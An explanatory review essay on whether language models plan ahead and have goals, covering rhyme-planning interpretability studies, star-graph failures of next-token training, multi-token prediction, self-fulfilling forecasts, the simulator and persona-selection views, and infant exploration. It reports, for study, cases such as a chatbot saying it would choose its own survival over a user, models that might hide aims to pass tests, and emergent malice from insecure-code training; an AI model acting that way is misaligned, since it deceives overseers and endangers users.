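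Hanna and Ameisen tested models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on sentences like the one about financial records. The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and its features for "accountant" raised the probability of "an". When they set such features to zero in models that had succeeded, the models got worse at "an". When they multiplied the features by five in models that had failed, many of the errors disappeared. This meets their definition of backward planning, over a distance of one word.

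In couplets, the same models mostly selected the rhyming sound late in the second line. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Near the end of the second line, features that mark an approaching line end made the model attend to the end of the first line and pick up the rhyming sound. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced that sound with another, the larger models rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time, which satisfies the first condition. But the words the model then wrote in the middle of the line made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did, so Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning.

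Maar and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations over lines that end in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at a single token. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Google's Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered the rhyme towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

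Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of a line prepares its ending. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance would predict. Lines steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as reliably as unsteered lines led to their original one. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal, even among models with a billion weights.

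These results are compatible if open models mostly prepare the last few words of a line. Once a line has reached "in the", "night" is already more likely than most other words, and it would count as prepared in the deletion test. Hanna and Ameisen found features of this kind in a small minority of couplets, including one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads, which carry information between tokens. These heads mattered mainly towards the end of the line, a much shorter horizon than Haiku's.

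Steering at the last word of the first line succeeded in all 23 models, but this alone is weak evidence of planning. The steering may only change which sound the first line appears to end in, which would also affect a model that looks back for a rhyme only at the last moment. Steering at the line break is a better test because it leaves the first line's last word untouched. It had a pronounced effect in only two of the models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

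Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found the same division with a different method. They distinguish between information that a probe can read at the line break and information that the model uses there. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, probes could predict the rhyme from activations at the line break, about eight tokens ahead. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. To test whether the models used the information, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a prompt with another rhyme. Gemma3 27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of cases. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost never did, although they readily switched when the replacement was at the last word. Size alone can't explain the difference, since Llama is more than twice as large as Gemma.

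*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) gives the strictest definition. A feature counts as a plan only if it points towards a later token and suppressing it early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token. By this standard, Gemma-2-2B improvised when it completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

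The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which in Python takes an extra instruction containing the index 1. A feature for that "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the instruction. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. Of 60 tasks that the model could solve, they classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left 36 unclassified. They found no clear rule for when the model plans and when it improvises.

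Three of the groups also tested base models and found planning in them. Gemma's base version solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for both the right formula and a wrong one, and it answered correctly once Nainani and colleagues suppressed the features for the wrong formula. Maar and colleagues could also steer the base versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B at the line break, although instruction-tuned models generally rhymed better and scored higher on planning. The base models Hanna and Ameisen tested were slightly better than the instruction-tuned ones at choosing "an", but much worse at choosing "is" or "are" when the choice depended on arithmetic.

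Pretraining on next-token prediction is therefore enough for some planning, and further training usually improves it. But the 13 planned tasks exaggerate the improvement. Nainani and colleagues chose them because the instruction-tuned model could solve them, so that model was bound to score 100%.

### The first step of a star graph

A simple puzzle shows how next-token training can fail to teach planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, used a star graph, in which several paths lead outwards from one starting point. A small version has two paths:

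S → A → B → C

S → D → E → F

The model receives the six arrows in random order, along with the start S and the goal F, and has to write the path "S D E F". Only the first step involves a choice. To choose D, the model can work backwards from F, finding the arrow from E to F and then the one from D to E.

Under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct beginning of the answer at every step. When it has to predict E, it already has D, so it only needs to look up the arrow that starts at D. The same trick works for F. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. A model that has learned only this trick gives A and D a probability of 0.5 each, so its loss is 1 bit on the first step and zero on the other two, an average of a third of a bit.

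The last third of a bit of loss is hard to remove because every link in the backward search has to work before the first prediction improves at all. The later steps could have taught the model those links, but the trick has already brought their loss to zero, so they no longer provide any training signal. When the trained model writes its own answer, it picks a path at random and follows it to the end without error, so with two paths it reaches the goal half the time.

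Bachmann and Nagarajan found this result with a pretrained GPT-2, a smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), none of these models beat chance even with two paths of five nodes. To check the diagnosis, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer with dummy tokens during training, so the models had nothing to copy from. Some models then learned the task, but the change didn't work consistently.

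A system that writes one token at a time could still solve such puzzles by first drafting the answer backwards, as "F E D S", and then copying it out in the right order. Each token in the backwards draft would need only one lookup.

The failure also depends on the shortcut. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced the star with a tree that branches at every step, so that the previous node no longer reveals the next one. Models with ordinary next-token training stayed at 50% on the star however much data they had, but on the tree they began to learn the task and improved with more data and larger model size.

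Natural text has a milder form of the same problem. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model that fails to predict "an" before "accountant" still receives the correct "an" as input when it has to predict the noun. The mistake increases the loss on one token but has no further effect. They suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan, and that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may increase it, because the model then has to continue from its own bad choices.

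### Predicting several tokens at once

Another way to make models look further ahead is to change what they predict. In multi-token prediction, the network has k output layers instead of one, and at each position it predicts the next k tokens from the same preceding text. The loss is the average over all of them:

loss = −(1/T) × Σₜ (1/k) × Σₘ log pₘ(token t+m | tokens up to t), with m running from 1 to k

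When k = 1, multi-token prediction is ordinary next-token prediction. Huang and colleagues use the extra output layers only during training and generate text one token at a time from the first output layer. DeepSeek-V3, the base of the reasoning model R1, was also trained with multi-token prediction.

On the star graph with two paths of five nodes, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. Huang and colleagues also saw gains on other puzzles. In 3-SAT, where the task is to assign true or false to variables so that every clause holds, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 28% with two tokens and 87% with seven. In Countdown, where the task is to combine given numbers into a target number, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

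Predicting extra tokens also helped on the branching tree, where the Clever Hans cheat doesn't work, so blocking the cheat can't be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues looked for the rest of the explanation by analysing a simplified transformer with two layers. For example, if the arrows are 3 → 7, 6 → 0, 7 → 2 and 3 → 6, the correct first step from start 3 to goal 0 is 6. With next-token training, the first layer has to find information for the second layer before the second layer has learned to use it, so neither layer gets a clear signal about what to change.

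With two-token training, the model must also predict the token after next, which here is the goal, 0. In the simplified model, the output layer for that extra prediction reads directly from the first layer. The first layer can therefore lower the loss on that prediction by attending to the goal in the question, whatever the second layer is doing. Once the first layer reliably supplies the goal, the second can find the arrow that ends there, which starts at 6, so the model learns to reason backwards from the goal. Huang and colleagues prove this for the simplified network on the smallest star graph, and they observe similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer on larger star graphs.

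Multi-token prediction can also teach false connections. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. Both C and D lead to E, so learning that E comes two steps after A also strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data. They reduced such errors by adding a loss that ties the model's forecasts to its actual activations at the later positions.

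All of this is still prediction of existing text, with no reward for reaching the goal. Next-token training can therefore fail to teach planning, as it does on the star graph, but reward isn't the only way to fix this.

### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has made a more general argument against generating text one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

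P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 500, this is 0.99^500, or about 0.007. A model that was right 99% of the time at each token would almost never produce a correct page of text. LeCun concludes that the method itself is at fault and proposes a different architecture.

This argument points to a real mismatch between training and generation. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how a model trained only on correct text must continue from its own mistakes when it generates, so errors can compound. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained only on shortest paths through Manhattan had a similar weakness and rarely recovered from random detours.

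The formula depends on two strong assumptions, though. One is that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. In practice, most of the risk comes from a few tokens. If only five of the 500 tokens involve a decision that could ruin the answer, and each of them goes wrong 1% of the time, the answer is correct 95% of the time. The star graph violates the assumption even more plainly, because the model has a 50% chance of error at the first step and almost none afterwards. Its accuracy would be about the same on paths of five nodes and paths of 50, as long as it can follow the arrows.

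The other assumption is that errors can't be repaired. Suppose instead that at each token, a text that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and one that has gone wrong recovers with probability c. In the long run, the text is on track a fraction c/(c + e) of the time. With e = 0.01 and c = 0.1, that is 91%, and it doesn't fall further as the text gets longer. Whether a model can recover depends on its training. In the Manhattan experiments, the transformer trained on random walks handled nearly all the detours, although it too was trained only on next-token prediction.

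Current systems make the simple version of the argument hard to defend. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before a short answer. Agents also work on programming tasks for hours. Under the formula, a model needs an error rate below about 1 in 14,000 per token to have a better-than-even chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a fatal error. Models may succeed partly because their error rates are that low at the tokens that matter. But agents also run their programs, read the error messages and fix what went wrong, which the formula doesn't allow for.

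LeCun's conclusion holds better for mistakes that go undetected. If an agent misunderstands its instructions at the start and every later test passes, more steps won't help it recover. Longer tasks do carry more risk of such mistakes, but a system that planned the whole task in advance could make them too.

### Planning a text and wanting an outcome

Hidden planning is of interest partly for safety reasons, because a model that pursued a secret goal would be harder to catch if it could plan without writing the plan down. Hanna and Ameisen mention this risk and report that they saw little complex planning in the Qwen-3 models, though the planning they did see increased with model size.

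The ability to plan a text doesn't imply a preference about outcomes in the world outside it. When Haiku represents "rabbit" at the line break and chooses words that lead up to it, the expected ending influences the earlier choices. But that ending is a word on the page, and the network represents it because couplets usually rhyme. To have a preference about outcomes, the model would have to choose its words for their effect on the world.

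A fundraising letter shows the difference between planning text and pursuing a goal. Most such letters build up to a request for money, so a model that predicts them well may prepare that request several sentences in advance. Suppose rude letters raised more money than polite ones. A system that wanted the money and knew what worked would write a rude letter, while a model that only plans likely text would still write a polite one unless its prompt made a rude one more likely.

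## Does a model trained only to predict have goals?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses a short story to illustrate that a model has to represent what characters believe and want, much as Andreas argued. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the story, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he wants it too. He writes a lukewarm reference that leaves her little chance.

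The text depicts a goal, since it describes a man who wants a job and acts to get it. Saying that David, the persona, has this goal is a stronger claim, because it implies that he would act differently if something else served the goal better. For example, if a glowing reference would send Linda to another firm, where she could no longer compete with him, we would expect David to write one. Saying that the network has a goal means that it selects its words for some effect outside the story, whoever the story is about. David's scheming isn't evidence of that, because the same network would just as readily write about Linda's revenge.

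### Fixed text leaves nothing to influence

The main argument that prediction gives a network no goals of its own rests on the fact that the training text is fixed. Write D(x) for the share of the data that consists of text x, and p(x) for the probability the model gives to x. The pretraining loss, summed over all texts, is then:

loss = Σ D(x) × (−log p(x))

Now suppose that the model's outputs could affect which texts exist, so that D also depended on the weights. By the product rule of calculus, the slope of the loss with respect to any weight would have two parts:

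slope of loss = Σ D(x) × [slope of −log p(x)] + Σ [slope of D(x)] × (−log p(x))

The first sum is the ordinary correction, which fits the model's probabilities to the existing texts. The second would push the weights towards outputs that make texts that are hard to predict rarer and easy ones more common. In pretraining the second sum is zero because D is fixed, so however long training runs, it never changes a weight because of its effect on how predictable the world is. This also holds for pre-caching, which prepares for later tokens but doesn't change them.

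Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a person whose job is to predict the text of a manuscript in Oxford. That person might phone the librarian and ask for the text. A language model could probably explain how to make the call, but pretraining never rewarded a model for making one.

This argument concerns only what training rewards. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model's predictions never influenced its training data, so training didn't teach it to take such influence into account. Training didn't teach it to ignore that influence either. What the model does once people act on its predictions depends on how it generalises, which the training loss doesn't determine.

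### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose a service publishes the probability that each of many similar banks will fail within a year. If the forecast is 50%, so many depositors respond by withdrawing their money that half the banks fail. If the forecast is 10%, most depositors stay and only a tenth of the banks fail. Either forecast is accurate once the service has published it. A forecast that makes itself true in this way is called a fixed point.

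The two forecasts don't have the same expected loss, however:

at 50%: −0.5 × log₂ 0.5 − 0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit

at 10%: −0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits

Training on a fixed record of past bank failures would not change either forecast, because each matches the failure rate in its own record. A procedure that tried both forecasts on real banks and kept the one with the lower loss would choose 10%. That forecast is also better for depositors, but the loss does not measure this. If a forecast of 99% started a panic that ruined 99% of the banks, its expected loss would be only 0.08 bits, and the same procedure would choose it over the other two.

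Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar case with share prices. Investors trade on the forecasts of a model trained on historical prices and news. If it predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. Even investors who understand this are better off selling if they expect the others to sell. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a system that chose among fixed points would favour highly predictable worlds, and they note that living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

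The researchers consider asking the model what would happen if nobody read its forecast. To make this a real possibility, users could promise to ignore the forecast whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, and then ask the model about those occasions. The researchers are pessimistic about this remedy, partly because other AI systems might predict the forecast and act on it anyway.

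In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when learning systems exploit their influence on their own data. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the system's score, and hidden if the system still learns as though the incentive weren't there.

In the simplest test, a system repeatedly forecasts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. Forecasting zero for both gives the lowest expected loss on the current step. But if the system forecasts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will have no randomness on the next step. Forecasting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now but removes the other number's entire variance from the next step's loss.

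Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to exaggerate, because gradient descent corrects each forecast only for that forecast's own error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often exaggerated, even though the loss function had not changed. A learner that had happened to exaggerate earlier now had easier numbers to predict, so it scored better and the procedure copied it.

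Besides such selection, the learning method can also bring out a hidden incentive. In another test, a learner chose between two actions, one of which gained half a point immediately but lost a full point on the next step. The researchers set the learner to count only immediate rewards, so it should have taken the half point every time. With Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, it mostly chose the other action in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its last action, so when it chose the action with the delayed benefit, it often received the benefit of having chosen that action on the previous step. Q-learning then counted that benefit towards its estimate for the current action.

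They also simulated a news service whose recommendations changed what its readers liked and which readers stayed. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also made it change its readers faster. Since the simulation assumed that recommendations influence readers, it can't show how strong the effect would be in a real service. It does show that changing the training method can increase the effect even when the prediction task stays the same.

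Pretraining on fixed text gives a model no incentive to influence the world through its predictions. Choosing the best of a hundred training runs by their loss would not create one either, as long as the text used for the comparison is also fixed. The argument fails when developers train or select a system on what happened after people read its predictions. A weak form of this feedback already connects successive models. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes how an explanation from one model can spread through papers and blogs into the text that trains the next. This feedback favours outputs that people repeat, even if no model aims to be repeated.

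### Simulators and role play

A network without goals could still produce goal-directed text by simulating characters that have goals. The pseudonymous writer janus proposed thinking of models like GPT-3 as simulators in 2022. The laws of physics govern everything a chess player does, but the goal of winning belongs to the player. Similarly, on this view, the network is a rule for continuing text, and characters with goals are among the things that appear when a program applies the rule repeatedly.

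Janus inferred that a model can get better at prediction without getting better at pursuing any particular aim, since it can predict both clever and foolish people, and people who want opposite things. The model also doesn't steer a story toward what its characters want. An ambitious villain may well fail through arrogance, because villains in stories often do.

Janus objected to descriptions of GPT as an agent that cares only about predicting text or playing roles. Janus argued that such an agent should steer towards text that is easy to predict and try to prevent anyone from switching it off, and that nothing in GPT's training gives a reason to expect either behaviour.

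Some readers took "simulator" to mean that the network contains a detailed running model of the world, which the analogy doesn't require. A more serious objection was that the word describes the purpose of the training, and that it is an empirical question what kind of network the training produces.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe chatbots as playing characters. One of their examples is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which reportedly told a user in 2023 that it would probably choose its own survival over his. They attribute this to the training text, in which nearly everyone who writes "I" is a person with a body and a fear of death. It isn't clear whether such a character would try to preserve the computers it runs on, the program that serves all its users, or only the current conversation.

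Shanahan and colleagues compare this vagueness to a game of twenty questions. A person asked to think of an object picks one at the start. A model doesn't have to, because each answer only needs to be consistent with the earlier ones. If the player gives up, the model names an object that fits, but if the player regenerates the reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits. They think the character is unsettled in the same way, because many characters are compatible with the conversation so far and each new sentence rules some of them out. A persona may therefore have no definite goal until the text commits it to one. A model can settle on an object by first writing it down in hidden notes, and it could settle on a goal in the same way.

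Some role-played goals are definite enough to test. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a base model that plays a dishonest car dealer with two customers, one who knows only the car's mileage and one who knows only its age. To play the part well, the model has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. Its lies would then depend on what they could achieve, as the working definition of goal-directed behaviour requires, so it is reasonable to say that the dealer has the goal of overcharging people. If the prompt described an honest dealer instead, the same network would play a character without that goal.

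Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the network itself has no preferences or goals, not even simulated ones, and that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down". They limit the claim to base models and say that reinforcement learning may start to break down the distinction between the simulator and its characters. They also warn against finding the conclusion too reassuring, because a model that is only playing a thief could still trick someone into sending money if it had access to email.

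### Aims that the loss does not mention

A pretrained network might try to influence the world even though pretraining doesn't reward it for doing so. Hubinger and colleagues list several processes that could produce a network's predictions. The network might simply predict. It might be an agent that works out which output would minimise its loss. Or it might be an agent with an unrelated aim that predicts accurately only because bad predictions would lead training to change it. All three could make identical predictions on the training text and so have the same loss. The agent with the unrelated aim would behave differently only later, when it had more to gain from doing something other than predicting accurately.

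A network that predicts the behaviour of people who plan probably needs some mechanism for planning, which makes this possibility more plausible. It is unclear whether training would ever lead the network to use that mechanism to pursue an aim of its own.

Hubinger and colleagues think pretraining is relatively unlikely to produce a model that has some other aim and behaves well just to get through training, because training tends to find simple solutions. Once a network has a good model of the world, the aim of predicting the next token takes very little to specify. An aim like satisfying human preferences takes much more, so training is more likely to replace it with a simpler one. Knowing that it is being trained also helps a network very little in predicting ordinary text, and without that knowledge it couldn't behave well for this reason.

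They acknowledge that a good predictor also has to represent how people collected its training data and how that procedure would extend to new situations, which might take as much to specify as an unrelated aim would. Nobody can yet measure simplicity in the relevant sense, so the argument makes hidden aims in base models less plausible but doesn't rule them out.

The researchers also suggest experiments. In one, they would tell a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment those people will run next and how it will turn out. A model that favours self-fulfilling predictions should tend to predict simple experiments. The researchers would then repeat the question but tell the model that people will ignore its answer.

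A model asking for money or objecting to a shutdown would be weaker evidence of goals, because people in the training text do both, and a good predictor of people would reproduce that. Hubinger and colleagues therefore propose testing models for these tendencies and comparing the results with people's. If a model showed them far more strongly than people do, that would be some evidence that it wasn't just predicting a person. But passing the tests wouldn't prove that a model is harmless, since a model that was hiding its aims would try to pass them.

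### The persona selection model

Most people use language models that have been post-trained to act as assistants. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think the simulator view largely carries over to these models. In their account, a network learns to simulate many personas during pretraining, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, someone who talks to Claude is talking to something like a character in a story that the network generates. Marks and colleagues call this the persona selection model and collect the evidence for it, but they don't present the idea as new.

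Much of the evidence comes from unexpected side effects of training. A model trained to put security holes into code without being asked can also begin to express a wish to harm people. According to the persona selection model, this happens because the examples suggest that the Assistant is malicious, since someone who sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious. If users in the training examples ask for insecure code, this broader change doesn't occur, because complying with a request doesn't suggest malice. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also wrote that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might.

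A critic objected that the theory could have explained the model remaining harmless just as well, since most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. A defender answered that the training examples looked deliberate, and the critic conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away. Predictions made before an experiment would test the theory better than explanations of known results.

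Pretraining can also supply a goal that nothing in post-training encouraged. Researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for a reply, including a reminder not to reveal its secret goal. The model's continuation gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's training rewarded an interest in paperclips. The text expresses a goal, but there is little reason to think that either the usual Assistant or the network has it.

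Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant persona explains, and they describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system running a simulation. The Assistant lives in the simulation and may have goals, but the network has none. At the other extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories that has become a popular emblem for language models. On this view, the network plays the Assistant for alien reasons and could one day stop.

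One intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism determines which persona appears. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play someone who knows the results and lies about them. Or it might normally play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, so the system as a whole misleads users even though neither persona lies. Similarly, a model could keep users talking by switching to whichever persona they find most engaging, even if none of the personas wants to keep them talking.

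These views differ mostly about post-trained models. Marks and colleagues only briefly mention the idea that a base model might already be a shoggoth, and note that people typically regard base models as predictors with no agency of their own.

Even post-trained models usually continue text as a base model would when it isn't formatted as a conversation. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that normally surround a user's message. The model continued with closing brackets and settings, as though the request were part of a programming notebook. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, since the network shows no sign of coherent goals when it isn't playing the Assistant. It is weaker evidence against a network that hides its goals, because such a network would presumably continue the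 text the same way.

### A coin that lands the right way up

In rarer cases, the Assistant's preferences appear in text that the Assistant isn't writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who says that a coin flip will decide between two tasks. If the coin lands heads, the model is to calculate the probability of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, one of its favourite tasks in Anthropic's earlier tests. If it lands tails, the model is to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply as harmfully as possible, one of its least favourite. The message stops just before the user announces the result, and the model has to continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

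This is a very poor prediction for a fair coin. If we count only the words "heads" and "tails", the model gave "heads" a probability of about 99%. Its average loss on fair tosses would be 3.2 bits, compared with 1 bit for a model that gave both sides equal probability.

A habit of writing "heads" can't explain the result, because the researchers tested each pair of tasks twice, with the liked task once as heads and once as tails. They paired each of five tasks the model likes with each of five it dislikes, which made 50 variants. Sonnet 4.5 gave substantially higher probabilities to the side with the liked task, while its base model typically stayed around 50%.

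Post-training therefore changed how the network continues a user's text, not only how it writes the Assistant's replies. This is evidence against the strictest version of the operating-system view, that a post-trained network is still purely a predictor. Further evidence is that Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time it was given a list of instructions for making anthrax outside a conversation. A pure predictor would have continued the list.

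Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, but the experiment can't show which is correct. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, as in the shoggoth view. It may have learned to predict a world in which things generally go the way the Assistant prefers. Or the Assistant's traits may have carried over to the other characters the network plays, including the user with the coin.

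The result also doesn't show that the model had a goal of avoiding the harmful task. A novelist who dislikes cruelty may make a fictional coin toss come out in a character's favour without expecting to change anything outside the book. By the working definition, the bias is goal-directed only if it depends on what writing the word would bring about. An experimenter could test this by telling the model in some trials that a program will assign the task according to the word the model writes, and in others that the task is already fixed. The bias should be stronger in the first case if the model has this goal, and about the same in both if the Assistant's traits are merely carrying over into the user's text.

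The base model's result fits the view that prediction alone doesn't give a network preferences about outcomes, but the test was narrow. The researchers chose the tasks based on the post-trained model's preferences. A base model with preferences about something else, such as who wins a chess game, would also have stayed near 50%.

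## How do animals and people seek information, and how does that differ from prediction?

Goals are hard to measure, but the value of a question has a standard measure. We can use it to identify exactly where seeking information differs from predicting well, and it is part of a leading theory of why animals explore.

### What a question is worth

Expected information gain is the average amount by which an answer will reduce uncertainty. Write x for the unknown fact and H for entropy in bits:

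expected information gain = H(x) − Σ P(answer) × H(x | answer)

If a prize is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, the uncertainty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Asking "Is it in one of boxes 1 to 4?" leaves four possible boxes whatever the answer is, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so the question gains 1 bit. Asking "Is it in box 1?" finds the prize one time in eight, but otherwise leaves seven boxes, or 2.81 bits, so the average gain is 3 − 7/8 × 2.81, or 0.54 bits. Asking "Is it in any of the eight boxes?" gains nothing, because the answer is already known. Someone who halves the number of possible boxes with each question needs exactly three questions to find the prize, while someone who asks about one box at a time needs 4.4 on average.

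In a model of how the eyes search a scene, Mirza, Adams and colleagues (2016), in *Scene Construction, Visual Foraging, and Active Inference*, calculate the same quantity from the other side:

expected information gain = H(answer) − Σ P(x) × H(answer | x)

The first term measures how hard the answer is to predict, and the second measures how hard it would be to predict for someone who already knew where the prize was. If answers about the boxes are truthful, the second term is zero, so the best question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. The second term matters when chance affects the answer. For example, the result of a coin toss is as hard to predict as the answer to the best question about the boxes, but it reveals nothing about the prize.

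| Question | Expected loss on the answer | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Is it in one of boxes 1 to 4? | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Is it in box 1? | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Is it in any of the eight boxes? | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Will this coin land heads? | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The middle column is the cross-entropy loss of a perfect predictor. A system that chose its questions to keep this loss low would therefore keep asking whether the prize is in any of the eight boxes.

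Looking further ahead doesn't change the system's choice. If somebody will open all the boxes at the end, predicting where the prize turns up without asking a question adds 3 bits of loss. With the halving question, the answer adds 1 bit and the location adds 2, so the total is the same. If nobody will open the boxes, the question adds 1 bit of loss. Asking is worthwhile only if the system values what it will know afterwards or can use it for something.

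A model in pretraining doesn't choose which questions to ask, and it can't look for more text on a subject after a surprising passage.

### A kitten that walks and a kitten that rides

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether an animal can learn to use its eyes without controlling what it sees. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes how the two psychologists put pairs of kittens raised in the dark into a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and a mechanism carried the other around with it, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards the kittens faced a "visual cliff", with a shallow edge on one side and what looked like a deep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked told the two sides apart, but those that had been carried showed no sign of doing so.

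Held concluded that animals need to move themselves to develop such skills. In a later experiment, his group let kittens see with one eye while walking and with the other while being carried. The kittens then passed the cliff test only with the eye they had used while walking. Held's group also studied people who wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. People who walked around learned to correct for the shift, but people in wheelchairs didn't, even when they steered the chairs themselves. Apparently they had to see how their own walking changed their view.

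Other laboratories had trouble repeating some of this work, especially the kitten study. In one repetition, some kittens couldn't walk but watched toy cars racing around a track, while others could drive their own cart by lifting their heads. Bermejo and colleagues report that kittens that paid more attention to their surroundings passed the cliff test, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to interest them failed. The riders in the original study may have failed simply because they were bored.

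*Where Is the Action in Perception?* points out that the riders may instead have seen exactly what the walkers saw, but not yet learned which movements to make in response. The carousel experiment can't show whether this is true, because the cliff test measures only behaviour.

The rider is the closest animal counterpart to a model in pretraining, because another creature's movements determined everything it saw. Its failure supports the idea that an animal learns what its movements do by making them. It is much weaker evidence that watching teaches nothing about the world, especially given the toy car results. The experiment also didn't test whether kittens look for the most informative things.

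### Infants and the toy that went through a wall

Experiments on surprise come closer to information-seeking. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, showed 11-month-old infants a toy rolling behind a screen towards a wall. When the screen was removed, the toy was either resting against the wall or on the other side of it, as if it had passed through. Other infants saw a toy that seemed to float in mid-air after an experimenter pushed it off an edge, or one that stayed on its support.

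The 40 infants in this experiment then had a minute to play with the toy they had just seen and a new one. Those who had seen the toy do something impossible preferred it to the new one, while those who had seen something ordinary showed no clear preference. Infants in the first group also banged the toy more if it had seemed to pass through a wall and dropped it more if it had seemed to float. Each of the four groups had only ten infants, though, and the result for dropping narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

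Surprise also helped infants learn. In another experiment, infants saw the outcome of an event for ten seconds, and then an experimenter showed them that the toy made a sound, such as a squeak. Infants who had seen the toy do something impossible learned to connect it with the sound, while the others showed no sign of learning. Infants also didn't learn the connection when the experimenter demonstrated the sound with a different toy after the impossible event, as they would have if the surprise had only made them more excited in general.

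But a baby who bangs a toy that went through a wall may just be trying to make it happen again. Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, tested this by giving some infants an explanation for the event. They first repeated the wall experiment with 46 infants, who each had 30 seconds to play. After the impossible event, infants spent 3.8 seconds longer on the familiar toy than on the new one. After the ordinary event, the difference was 0.1 seconds. Then 20 other infants saw the impossible event, after which the experimenter turned the wall around to reveal a large hole in it. These infants did not prefer the familiar toy. Neither did another 20 in a repetition, but the drop in preference was only marginally significant that time.

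The infants lost interest once they had an explanation, which is good evidence that they wanted to find something out. This result fits the definition of information-seeking better than the banging does. However, the infants who saw the hole and those who saw the solid wall were in separate experiments, and the evidence for surprise-driven exploration comes largely from one laboratory.

*Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* offers a simpler explanation of infants' apparent experiments, in which an unexpected change just makes them try more things and they gradually discover which actions are informative. An infant could explore this way without expecting any particular action to help. The hole in the wall is harder to explain this way, because it should have left the infants just as surprised by what they had seen.

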